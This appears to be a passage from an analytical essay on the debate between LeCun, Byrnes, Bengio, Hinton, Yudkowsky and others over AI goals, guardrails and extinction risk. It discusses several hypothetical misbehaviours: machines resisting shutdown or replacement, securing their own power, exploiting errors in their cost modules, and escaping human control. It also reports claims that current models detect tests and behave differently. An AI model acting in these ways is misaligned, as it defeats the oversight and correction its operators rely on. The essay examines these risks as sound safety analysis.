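His alternative puts the goal in a separate part of the machine. One module perceives, another (the world model) predicts, a third computes costs and a fourth, the actor, proposes actions. There is also a short-term memory and a "configurator" that sets up the others for each task. When the machine plans, it goes through these steps:

1. The perception module turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world.
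2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun calls its energy, and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor changes the sequence to bring the total down, and the machine repeats the prediction until it has found a cheap plan.
6. The machine carries out the first action or two, looks at the world again and starts over.

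Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used forward models this way since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, the machine learns the world model and part of the cost function.

The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers fix. It is a weighted sum, u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, in which each term is a basic drive and the configurator sets the weights. LeCun's suggestions include penalties for damage and a low battery, and rewards for standing upright, satisfying curiosity and being around people. He also suggests making human pain unpleasant to the machine, as a form of empathy.

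TC, the trainable critic, estimates how much intrinsic cost lies ahead, so the machine doesn't have to simulate the distant future every time. To train the critic, the machine retrieves a past state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimate for that state and the later cost. After a few falls down stairs, a robot's critic would assign a high cost to standing at the top of a staircase, before any further damage occurred.

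LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed to both learning and outside modification, so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour. This is in tension with his 2019 reply to Russell that designers could always add new terms when something went wrong. The two positions are consistent if engineers make the change by replacing the machine with a new version. But the version already running would judge its replacement by the old costs, so it would have the coffee robot's incentive to avoid being switched off, unless those costs already account for that incentive.

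Suppose a machine with a guardrail in its planner is choosing among three plans. For each plan, it multiplies the harm that its cost module measures by a weight, then adds the result to the plan's task cost.

| Plan | Task cost | Measured harm | Real harm | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, slow and safe | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B, fast and harmful | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
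| C, harmful in a way the module misses | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If only A and B are available, the machine chooses B at a weight of 1 because the time saved outweighs the harm. A weight of 2 would prevent this, as would a strict rule against any plan with measured harm, and LeCun's more recent descriptions of guardrails sound like strict rules. Once plan C is available, the machine chooses it at both weights and under the strict rule, and raising the weight further changes nothing. The design can guarantee that the machine accounts for the harm it measures, which is valuable, but someone still has to make sure the measurement matches the actual harm.

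The 2022 design also does not check every action against its guardrails, a gap that LeCun's summaries tend to leave out. Because planning is slow, the machine can turn practised plans into reflexes. In this reactive mode, it picks an action directly from what it perceives, without using the world model or the cost. The reflexes imitate plans that took the guardrails into account, but only approximately, and the imitation may be worst in unfamiliar situations.

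### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give brain-like AI good motives, has written the most detailed criticism of the safety side of LeCun's proposal. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to powerful AI and shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what that AI will look like. But he objects that LeCun's paper describes the intrinsic cost in only a few phrases and never explains what to put in it. Byrnes thinks a machine built from those phrases would probably try to escape human control.

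Byrnes starts with hunger, pain and curiosity, three of the drives LeCun lists. If the machine is built to avoid a low battery and predicts that people may decline to recharge it, it has an incentive to secure its own power supply. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Byrnes doesn't think removing the three drives would help much, because curiosity may be necessary for the machine to learn at all, and the same problem arises with useful goals such as designing a better solar cell.

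LeCun could reply that people have these drives too and mostly get along because they also have social ones. Byrnes agrees that this is how people manage it, but says that nobody knows how to write the social drives down. Since LeCun gave no procedure for doing so, Byrnes guessed at one and invited correction. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and score it from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is happy, is praising the robot or is in pain. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the scores, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. A machine with this design could score almost perfectly by strapping people into beds with heroin drips, as long as they kept thanking it in their delirium.

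Byrnes uses heroin drips as an example, not a specific prediction, to point to two places where the machine has to judge unfamiliar situations. The frozen network must score scenes unlike its training video, and the critic must rate plans unlike anything in memory. Both will make mistakes, as any learned system does, and because the planner searches for plans that rate well, it will tend to find terrible plans that are rated well by mistake. Bengio had made much the same point to LeCun in 2019, about generators that exploit the errors of a frozen discriminator.

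One reader replied that the cost module would receive the world model's abstract representations rather than raw video. Byrnes conceded that this might make the first kind of error less common. But people would then have to label representations they can't read. Those representations would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the intrinsic cost stayed fixed, and a fixed rule about human pain would need a stable representation of it. I find this the most awkward point for LeCun because the problem arises from his own design.

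Another forum reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposed changes to the architecture. It also pointed out that humans fall for plans that exploit their own errors of judgement, citing AI developers as an example, and recommended that machines reason from scientific theories instead of intuitive guesses. This is a reasonable research direction, but it is far from a cost function that developers could implement.

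The exchange also brought out an advantage of LeCun's approach. Byrnes said that researchers know which part of this type of design holds the world model and which holds the critic, even if each is a mess of a trillion numbers, and that this gives them ways to intervene. A language model has no such labelled parts. LeCun therefore has some basis for calling his machines more controllable, but he hasn't shown that anyone knows what to write in the most important part.

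### Making AI safe the way engineers made jetliners safe

LeCun thinks engineers will solve open problems like this as they build. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (2023) collects several of his statements, including one that this won't be easy, just as making jetliners reliable wasn't. But he thinks calling the problem unsolvable is "extremely premature" and most likely wrong.

This argument is stronger than proponents sometimes acknowledge. Nobody proved that jetliners were safe before the first one flew, and engineers learned much of what they know about safe aircraft from aircraft that failed. Byrnes takes the existence of decent people as evidence that a solution probably exists, though he worries that producing a decent person may require a human body and a childhood among humans, at human speed.

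Byrnes and LeCun disagree mainly about the order of the work. Byrnes compares LeCun's plan to bioengineering a new intelligent species and only later asking whether it will care about people. He would stop all other work until researchers had answered that question. If they develop the rest of the architecture first and publish it, people could learn how to build capable, callous machines before they learn how to build kind ones. LeCun would say that researchers can't make a machine safe before they know how it works. Both could be right, in which case the outcome depends on the time between the first working machine and the first dangerous one, which LeCun expects to be long.

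Testing current AI also differs from testing an aircraft, which can't detect that it is in a wind tunnel. In an April 2026 podcast interview, Bengio told Robert Wiblin that the leading AI models often detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Engineers who rely on tests to find faults could therefore miss them. LeCun can answer that these are language models, with goals nobody chose, whereas his machines would keep their costs in a known place. That helps with the intrinsic cost, but his machines would also learn a critic and a set of reflexes, which would still need testing.

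LeCun's other precedent, as in 2019, is law. In the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described the legal code as an objective function for people, since it lists what they can't do and the penalties for doing it. But legislators have spent millennia closing loopholes that clever people found, and penalties work partly because a state is stronger than almost anyone who breaks its laws. Both facts make the precedent less reassuring when the lawbreaker is a machine smarter than the legislators.

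### Three meanings of one word

LeCun and Byrnes mean similar things by "intelligence", but much of the wider dispute comes from people who mean different things by it. Proponents of the risk arguments usually mean the ability to achieve goals in many situations, whatever the goals are. Russell treats a machine as intelligent to the extent that it can be expected to achieve its objectives. A very capable planner can have a foolish goal under this definition, because ability and goals are separate.

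Mitchell thinks the idea of such a creature is incoherent. She holds that intelligence is closely tied to having a body, growing up in a culture and acquiring common sense, and that goals develop through the same process. A machine able to outwit all of humanity would have to understand people extremely well, and she finds it hard to see how it could then pursue a foolish goal with no sense that it was foolish.

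Proponents tend to reply that the machine would understand people but not care about them. Byrnes compares it to sociopaths, who can act kindly to gain someone's trust without valuing kindness. The comparison shows that someone can understand people without caring about them, but it doesn't address Mitchell's main claim, which is about how a mind becomes intelligent. Sociopaths also have bodies and cultures, and they rarely devote their lives to a single arbitrary goal like making paperclips. Proponents who repeat that any goal is logically compatible with any level of ability address only what is possible, and don't answer her question about what people are likely to build.

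Mitchell's side has the opposite problem. If she won't call a machine intelligent unless it has human common sense, proponents can accept her definition and still worry about machines that are merely very capable. When Thorstad talked to GPT-4o, it refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. This suggests that broad ability may come with a grasp of human priorities, as Mitchell would expect, but it also helps proponents, because the model got that grasp from text, without a body or a childhood.

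LeCun and Mitchell both say that language models lack the common sense people get from the physical world, but on the relation between intelligence and goals, LeCun is much closer to Russell. LeCun's architecture keeps what the machine knows in one module and what it pursues in another. If Mitchell is right that the two can't be separated, his safety plan has a serious problem, since it relies on designers choosing the cost functions independently of what the machine learns. If LeCun is right, her argument fails, because nothing in his design prevents someone from attaching a foolish cost function to an excellent world model. I haven't seen either of them challenge the other on this.

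LeCun also doesn't address the proponents' concern, though this is less obvious in his case. He agrees with them that intelligence comes with no particular goal, and he finds this reassuring because engineers can then choose a good one. The same freedom alarms the proponents, because engineers could choose a bad goal by mistake.

### Bengio and LeCun after Delhi

In February 2026 Bengio and LeCun disagreed about whether AI should have goals. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Bengio spoke in favour of AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. LeCun responded on Facebook, and the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his post. According to LeCun, Bengio had said that goals would bias a system in dangerous ways by giving it drives and desires, and that the right model was an idealised human scientist.

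LeCun wrote that he disagreed with the whole premise, because no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but said this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. His recommendation was "the exact opposite of Yoshua's". He wrote that AI systems should have goals, including guardrails, and should be built so that they can only fulfil those goals within those guardrails.

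Bengio had already presented his proposal, Scientist AI, in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) as a safer alternative to AI agents and a way to monitor them. He told Wiblin that a language model learns what a person would say next, whereas Scientist AI would be trained to estimate the probability that a statement is true. It would resemble a weather model, which forecasts rain without any preference about the weather. It could estimate the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and the operators could block the action if the chance was too high.

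Part of the disagreement with LeCun is about the word "objective". Scientist AI has an objective in the sense that its training rewards accurate predictions, but it is supposed to have no objective about how the world should turn out. LeCun's claim that nothing useful works without an objective is plausible in the first sense but false in the second, since weather forecasting models are useful and have no objective about what the weather should be. His own world model is a predictor of this kind. It calculates what would follow from an action, and the cost module supplies the preferences.

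Bengio's and LeCun's views moved closer still that spring. Bengio admitted to Wiblin that he could have explained his idea better, because he had so heavily emphasized predictors that don't act, while companies and their customers want agents. He now thinks an honest predictor can be turned into an agent. The operators ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and also satisfy a safety goal, and they use the answers to choose what to do. This closely resembles LeCun's scheme, in which the machine predicts the results of its actions, scores them against a task and a set of guardrails, and picks the best.

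Bengio and LeCun still differ on how to make a system safe. LeCun relies on fixed costs, while Bengio wants to establish that the predictor is honest before anyone attaches goals to it, and has been working on mathematical guarantees that it won't develop goals of its own. Bengio would state the safety goal in ordinary language and let the predictor judge whether an action meets it. This might handle plan C in the table above better, since a system that understands what people mean by harm could recognise harms nobody listed. But the predictor would have to be accurate about situations it has never seen, so a version of Byrnes's objection applies here too. Bengio also says his guarantees cover only what an AI does of its own accord and don't protect against people who use it to do harm.

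Bengio and LeCun share a verdict on language models but disagree about the cause. Bengio thinks the models pick up unintended goals from imitating people and from being rewarded for pleasing them. LeCun says they have no objectives. I think Bengio is closer to the truth about current products. LeCun himself told Manyika that companies have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to favour the highly rated ones, which is training towards an objective by any normal standard. LeCun's claim does fit the pure text predictor that a company starts with. On either account, the developers haven't properly chosen what the system pursues, and both men would like them to.

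Bengio told Fortune (2026) that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, but was now "very confident" that AI without hidden goals can be built. He has moved closer to LeCun on whether good design can prevent loss of control, but not on whether companies will adopt such a design in time. Neither man has shown his design working at full scale. As of April 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, had raised about $35 million, while a model to rival the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio also hadn't yet published the mathematics.

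### How LeCun's predictions have fared

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found his own company, as Ngo (2026) reports in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*. He is executive chairman of the company, AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) traces his public break with Meta to a disagreement over the future of AI, since he doesn't believe that scaling up language models will lead to superintelligence. There is some early evidence for his own approach. Language Log describes robot arms that used one of Meta's JEPA models to plan how to pick up and place objects, without training on that task.

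His predictions about what language models can't do look weaker. In 2022 he claimed that specifying a goal in such a model was essentially impossible, but people now routinely give AI agents goals in plain English. In a World Economic Forum podcast he said of agentic AI that "nobody knows how to do it", yet by 2026 companies were selling agents built on language models, and agents' misbehaviour had become a safety problem in its own right. At the Delhi summit he granted that AI can pass the bar exam and excel at mathematics olympiads (Gairola, 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*). This is hard to reconcile with his 2022 view that the models were capable of only "very limited forms of reasoning".

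LeCun defends his prediction by arguing that the successful systems have changed. He told Manyika that some of them generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, and that these are "no longer pure LLMs". This technical point is fair and partly vindicates his claim that text prediction alone wouldn't be enough. But it also makes his prediction very hard to refute, because any addition that works takes the system out of the category he was criticising. Whether a dangerous system is a pure language model or one with search and reward training added matters little for existential risk.

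His argument about learning from the physical world is stronger. In Delhi he repeated a favourite comparison, that no car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can. But a machine that needs a million times more practice than a teenager can still end up driving better. He also told Manyika that language models fail on the endless supply of unusual questions their trainers didn't anticipate. This is a good reason to doubt the models' reliability, but it gives little reason to expect that they can't do damage.

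LeCun has forecast human-level AI sooner than his reputation suggests. In a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thought it could come within five to ten years, though probably not from language models. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he hoped for it "within the decade", with luck. He was more cautious in Delhi, where, according to Deepali's *LeCun at AI India Impact Summit* (2026), he said it could arrive gradually, within the lifetimes of younger generations. Asked about superintelligence, he answered "Possibly not in mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). These answers may be consistent, since superintelligence could come long after human-level AI. But five to ten years is little time to repeat what aviation did over several decades, and his comparison with engineers worrying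 about turbojets in 1930 doesn't fit such a near forecast.

LeCun predicted that language models would disappear by mid-2028, and that date hasn't arrived. The prediction matters to his safety argument as well as his reputation, because the guardrails he describes are for machines that he and others are still trying to build. If companies add to language models and reach dangerous capabilities before those machines exist, they will do so with systems that he calls intrinsically unsafe.

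## Arguments on X over extinction risk, 2023 to 2025

LeCun also used Twitter, which became X in July 2023, to defend his ideas about safe AI design in short posts that anyone could reply to. His opponents there included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Hinton. The arguments often began with a technical question but usually soon moved on to other subjects.

### Yudkowsky and corporate law, April 2023

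Yudkowsky is a self-taught researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that superintelligent machines would probably kill everyone. In March 2023 he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He and LeCun argued on Twitter a month later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) preserved the conversation in *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* because he had seen nobody else do so, and added a hostile commentary.

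LeCun said engineers should guarantee that a system pursues its objectives by making it optimise them while it is running. They must then choose objectives that fit human values, which he thought was less difficult than Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted the first step, since any sufficiently intelligent system will be good at pursuing whatever objectives it has. He thought the whole problem was choosing objectives that fit human values. For example, a satnav that minimises journey time optimises while it is running, but it may still send lorries down a village lane.

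The two men found their point of disagreement within a couple of posts, faster than LeCun and Russell had in 2019. LeCun then defended the second part by analogy, writing that people have long set objectives for superintelligent entities and today call it corporate law.

Yudkowsky asked whether LeCun was really staking everyone's life on the assumptions that AIs would be as friendly to humans as the humans inside corporations are, that companies run entirely by fast machines would be no better than today's companies at getting around the law, and that a superintelligence would be as easy to align with the law as an ordinary firm.

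He also denied that a corporation is superintelligent in the relevant sense. "Humans really scale very poorly," he wrote, and he doubted that all of Meta's employees combined were more brilliant in every way than the mathematician John von Neumann. He argued that a crowd with spears will overrun one defender with a spear, but Garry Kasparov beat a huge online team led by four grandmasters at chess.

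A reader of Mowshowitz's transcript objected that most economic work is more like the battle than the chess game, because more people can do more things at once. Another replied that finding loopholes in corporate law is different, because a thousand average lawyers may never see what one exceptional lawyer sees. The second reader has the better point, since a machine's ability to evade its rules depends more on depth of insight than on headcount. LeCun's analogy also has little support from history. Mowshowitz cites Daniel Eth's reminder that the East India Company, an early corporation, acquired armies and took over a large part of the world.

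LeCun's stronger reply was that engineers design AI systems, which makes aligning them considerably easier than aligning people or corporations. Yudkowsky could have asked how much of a trained system anyone designs. But in the same post LeCun told him to stop, saying his scaremongering was already hurting people, and the technical discussion ended there.

LeCun said that a high-school student had written to him after falling into a deep depression over predictions of an AI apocalypse. Yudkowsky remarked that LeCun was a lead employee at Facebook, which had itself contributed to plenty of teenage depression, but granted that this couldn't justify his own conduct. His main answer was that if an asteroid is falling, upsetting students is no reason to keep quiet about it. LeCun replied that this asteroid didn't exist, which was the original point of dispute.

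The Decoder's article *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair two leading researchers warn* describes messages from the online forum of PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt AI development. One person reported "months of grief", and another had trouble sleeping and eating. The messages prompted LeCun and François Chollet, a prominent AI researcher, to compare such groups to cults. Such distress is a good reason for proponents to think about how they talk to teenagers, but it has no bearing on whether a machine would evade its rules.

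Five of the seven main arguments in this exchange were about mechanism (run-time objectives, choosing the right ones, corporate law, the limits of human groups and the advantage of design), and the other two were about the harm done by talking. Neither man gave a probability. In a related post that Mowshowitz quotes, LeCun wrote that scientists learn to avoid deluding themselves by doing a PhD and getting their work through peer review; Yudkowsky has no degree.

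### What the onlookers added

Readers of the transcript identified the disagreement more clearly than the two men had. LeCun had written that, at worst, researchers would fail to make human-level AI safe and so nobody would deploy it. Some readers took this as a claim of zero risk. One commenter said it conflated two claims, that there is no threat and that people will see the threat and stop. If LeCun meant the second, he and his critics disagree about how much warning there will be and whether companies such as Meta would hold back a profitable system that they couldn't make safe.

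LeCun had called a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone can respond, "utterly impossible". The commenter agreed that the most extreme version was very unlikely but put the probability of a takeoff lasting months above 10%, depending on the definition. People could collect evidence on how likely a months-long takeoff is, for example by tracking how quickly AI speeds up AI research. Neither LeCun nor Yudkowsky addressed that question in the thread.

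In a Facebook discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that week, preserved on the same page, LeCun said he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed that AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause and written about catastrophic uses of AI, and that Hinton had said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun then narrowed his claim, saying that Bengio probably didn't worry about a "Yuddite-style" hard takeoff.

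Both men signed the extinction statement the following month. That didn't strictly refute LeCun, but Hinton's later figure of 10% to 20% comes close. Aaronson could check LeCun's claim because it was about two living colleagues rather than a hypothetical machine, and one comment with two links was enough to correct it.

Most of Mowshowitz's other readers were less patient with LeCun. Several quoted Upton Sinclair's line that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. One wondered whether Mark Zuckerberg knew what his chief scientist was saying and whether he should replace him. Another objected that people should be more charitable because LeCun was a Turing laureate and had at least a rough plan for safety. Mowshowitz accused LeCun of bad faith and promised not to cover him further unless circumstances changed substantially, for example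 if LeCun changed his views.

### The lobbying charge, autumn 2023

By October 2023 governments were preparing for an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Union was finishing its AI Act, so the debate over AI risk could now affect laws. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* reports that LeCun wrote a Facebook post that month asking experts who didn't believe in extinction threats to speak up, which set off a debate with Bengio in the comments.

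On X, Tegmark urged LeCun to answer the arguments instead of relying on snark. In his reply on 29 October, which DailyAI reproduces, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. If they succeeded, he argued, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet". He added that few of his academic colleagues believed in doomsday. On the technical question of how AI could be controlled, he said only that he had made concrete proposals for controllable systems.

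This exchange was about motive almost from the start. LeCun accused the executives of acting in their own interest and told the academics that they were helping the executives without meaning to. The charge against the academics is more interesting because it doesn't depend on anyone's dishonesty. Hinton and Bengio could be sincere, and even right about the risk, and still help a few companies dominate the industry.

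In an interview with CNBC, Hassabis denied LeCun's charge that he was seeking regulatory capture and disagreed with most of what LeCun had said. He also said that governments should start discussing superintelligence well before it was close. This responds to LeCun's usual objection that it makes no sense to write rules for machines nobody can yet design, but it doesn't show what DeepMind's lobbyists were asking for.

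Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) traced the quarrel to Ng, who had said that large technology companies were exaggerating the risk. X let users propose explanatory notes to appear under posts, and Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) preserves one from the day of LeCun's accusation. In it, a user wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran companies worth many billions of dollars and were engaged in corporate lobbying, "not battling against corporate lobbying".

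LeCun also had a stake in the dispute. His employer, Meta, had been giving its AI models away, so rules against open models would have hurt it. He told TIME that working there "colors my opinion, to some extent", a more candid admission than most people in the dispute made. Hinton, who had left Google partly to speak freely, had less to gain from rules that protected Google. These interests don't settle whether the risk is real, and most well-informed people had some stake in the matter.

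That autumn, Hinton posted that LeCun, by treating the risk of an AI takeover as minuscule, was giving great weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of equally qualified experts. Suppose, for illustration, that LeCun's own estimate is 0.1% and a colleague he respects estimates 10%. If he gives both estimates equal weight, he should arrive at about 5%. To stay as low as 0.2%, he has to give the colleague's estimate a weight of only 1%.

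LeCun can justify giving Hinton's view little weight if he knows where Hinton went wrong, and he thought he did. He told TIME that Hinton believed language models were smarter than they are and had therefore become alarmed about superintelligence. That explains why they disagree about timing, but it is less useful against Bengio's argument about imperfect objectives, which doesn't depend on language models. By the same reasoning, Hinton ought to give some weight to LeCun's view.

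### Two threads in November

The dispute resumed in late November, just after OpenAI's board had fired Altman and taken him back. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* that it was mainly about whether deep learning understands anything and how governments should regulate AI. The argument about understanding stayed fairly technical. In a collection of LeCun's posts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, he answers Hinton's question about whether he thought language models understood what they said. LeCun replied that current designs lacked world models and the ability to reason and plan, which he thought even a cat's level of intelligence required.

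Hinton could test that answer, but it concerned the machines' abilities, not their goals, so it couldn't settle the dispute about extinction. He could have conceded that language models don't understand anything and still worried about the cat-level planner LeCun hoped to build next.

In the thread on regulation, Tegmark criticised French resistance to the EU's proposed rules for the most general AI models, in terms that LeCun called "ignominious accusations of corruption". Cédric O, a former French minister then working with the French AI company Mistral, replied to Tegmark, and LeCun defended O. LeCun also told Tegmark that AI doomers were the "useful idiots" of the companies that keep their models closed, a more insulting version of a charge he had made in October.

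The like counts in the collection give a rough idea of which posts the audience preferred. LeCun's answer to Hinton received 649 likes, the line about useful idiots received 937, and what he called a "short and juicy tirade" received about 6,300. In the tirade he said, without giving arguments, that superhuman AI would come, would stay under human control and would neither dominate people nor kill them. Three posts prove little, because likes also depend on timing and on who happens to see a post, but LeCun could see the counts too. In another post, in Hugging Face's *Yann LeCun Tweets*, he proposed a "DeTuring Award" for people who try to scare society away from computers with imaginary risks.

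The length of posts on X only partly explains what LeCun left out of them. Futurism described his October accusation as lengthy, but he didn't use the space to explain a mechanism. His short posts did tend to omit qualifications he made elsewhere. In one, he wrote that AI systems are "white boxes that we design" and therefore much easier to align than humans or animals. Engineers can read every number inside a neural network, but they usually can't say what the numbers mean, a point Byrnes had already made about LeCun's own architecture. The post also left out LeCun's view, which he shared with other audiences, that language models were intrinsically unsafe.

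### The split over a California bill, 2024

The next dispute was over SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and to be able to shut down models under their control. The state could have sued a developer whose failures led to a disaster, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

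Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. LeCun and Ng opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet dataset helped start the deep learning boom. LeCun wrote on X that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few delusional think tanks. He was again focusing on his opponents' motives and how few they were, but his underlying objection was older and more precise.

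In an April 2023 conversation with Ng about the proposed six-month pause, LeCun said that governments should regulate products and leave research and development alone (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). He repeated this view to Wired and added that companies using AI in fields such as pharmaceuticals would already have to follow strict rules. Those remarks appear in TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*.

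The difference matters when a company publishes a model and a stranger adapts it to attack a power grid. If governments regulate only products and uses, the stranger is responsible. Under SB 1047, a court could also have asked whether the company took reasonable care before publishing the model. Proponents thought this essential because nobody can recall a published model once people have copied it. LeCun thought such liability would stop companies from publishing models at all. Both sides could be right, so the choice between the two approaches depends partly on how dangerous one expects the next models to be.

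In a post called "The Doomer's Delusion", LeCun connected such rules to extinction. The security engineer Alec Muffett reproduces the post in *It's nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*. It parodies a chain of reasoning that starts with "AI is likely to kill us all" and moves through control by a few companies, remote kill switches and permanent liability for developers to a ban on open source AI. But a person can accept the first claim and reject monopoly, or want liability without a ban. The bill's sponsors had also narrowed the shutdown duty to exclude copies outside the developer's control.

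The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. The second objection resembles LeCun's. The first might justify a broader law than Wiener's, because Newsom warned that smaller models could be dangerous too. The veto therefore didn't support either side's view on extinction. But the two sides had at least been arguing about cost thresholds, shutdown duties and who pays for a disaster, which they could debate without settling what a superintelligence would want.

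### Maternal instincts and two guardrails, 2025

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI, because a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted he didn't know how to do it.

LeCun, who usually disagreed with Hinton about AI risk, said in a LinkedIn reply that he agreed this time. He wrote that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what LeCun himself had been saying for years, which was to hard-wire AI systems so that they could act only to complete the objectives people gave them, subject to guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails, along with many simpler rules such as not running people over, and compared them to the instincts that evolution gave animals. His reply discussed only how AI systems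 should be designed, and didn't mention anyone's employer or lobbying, or how many experts held each view.

By 2025, LeCun's and Hinton's views had moved much closer. In 2023, LeCun told TIME that Hinton couldn't imagine how to make advanced AI systems safe. Two years later, both wanted machines to have built-in drives that make them care about people. Byrnes's objection that nobody knows how to write such drives down applied to both.

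But a mother doesn't submit to her baby. She takes the scissors away even if it screams. LeCun's two guardrails can conflict in the same way. His design adds up weighted costs, so let s be the cost to the machine of disobeying an order and e the cost of each unit of harm it expects people to suffer. Suppose someone orders it to shut down, and it predicts, perhaps wrongly, that this will cause 5 units of harm. It obeys only if s is greater than 5e. But then it will also obey an order to hurt somebody, as long as it expects less than 5 units of harm. If the designer lowers s to prevent this, the machine may refuse to shut down in order to protect people.

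A designer could treat the off switch as a special case, but would then need to decide who may press it. The example also shows how the two men differ more clearly than their earlier posts do. LeCun lists submission first and expects people to remain in charge. Hinton's comparison applies to a world where the machine is more capable than people and they depend on its goodwill. A motherly AI might keep everyone alive and well, but if it also decided which orders to ignore, people would still have lost control of their future.

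## The Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in front of a sold-out hall in Toronto, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. The host was the Munk Debates, a Canadian series that holds public debates about twice a year. Each speaker had six minutes to open and three to rebut the others. About 40 minutes of discussion and closing statements followed. The audience voted before and after the debate.

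Mitchell had debated the subject in the same series before. CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), a notice from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, announced that she had debated him on whether the quest for true AI was "one of the great existential risks of our time".

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four speakers for The Hub just before the debate and asked each which opposing argument they found most credible. In Griffiths (2023), LeCun names the problem of designing AI to be safe, but says he has a solution and so isn't worried. Mitchell names the deliberate misuse of AI. Tegmark and Bengio don't name any argument for thinking the risk is low. Tegmark talks about his relief that more people now take the danger seriously, and Bengio about how regulation could reduce it. Griffiths had prompted Tegmark with the idea of solving alignment and Bengio with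 regulation, so they may not have been avoiding the question, but the skeptics answered it more directly.

### The case for the motion

According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, Tegmark opened by arguing that the damage a technology can do has grown exponentially, from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. He used this against LeCun's plan to build AI, find its faults and refine it. Trial and error works for weaker technologies, he said, but not for something as powerful as superhuman intelligence.

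LeCun repeated that engineers would work up to such a machine gradually, starting with one about as clever as a mouse. This approach works if danger rises gradually with ability and if good behaviour at one level of ability is evidence about behaviour at the next. Tegmark doubted that it would work, but neither man offered much evidence. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who reviewed the debate in MLST's *Munk Debate on AI commentary*, complained that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism for extinction. Tegmark had listed three ways it could happen (a rogue machine, malicious users and competition that leaves people powerless), but he did not describe the events that would lead to extinction in any of them.

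Bengio argued that the brain is a biological machine, so there is no scientific reason people couldn't build a machine as smart. Digital machines would also have the advantage of sharing what they learn with one another. He expected such machines within a few years to a few decades, and thought that once the method was available, somebody would misuse it. He could call this "almost certain" in his interview because small risks add up across many groups. If 1,000 groups have access to a dangerous system and each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

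LeCun answered that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. He pointed out that social networks already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. But a 99% success rate, which is good enough for filtering hateful posts, may not be good enough for stopping attempts to release an engineered plague. Mitchell argued that terrorists can already find out online how to make weapons, and that society's resilience would still hinder them. She had told Griffiths that misuse was "the only plausible" route to extinction, though she didn't believe in it either.

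### The case against

LeCun mainly argued that making AI safe is an engineering problem, and he proposed objective-driven AI as the solution. He wanted the resulting systems to be open, with millions of people contributing and checking knowledge, as they do for Wikipedia. He had reminded Griffiths of the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, including Project Orion, to show that people abandon technologies they can't make safe.

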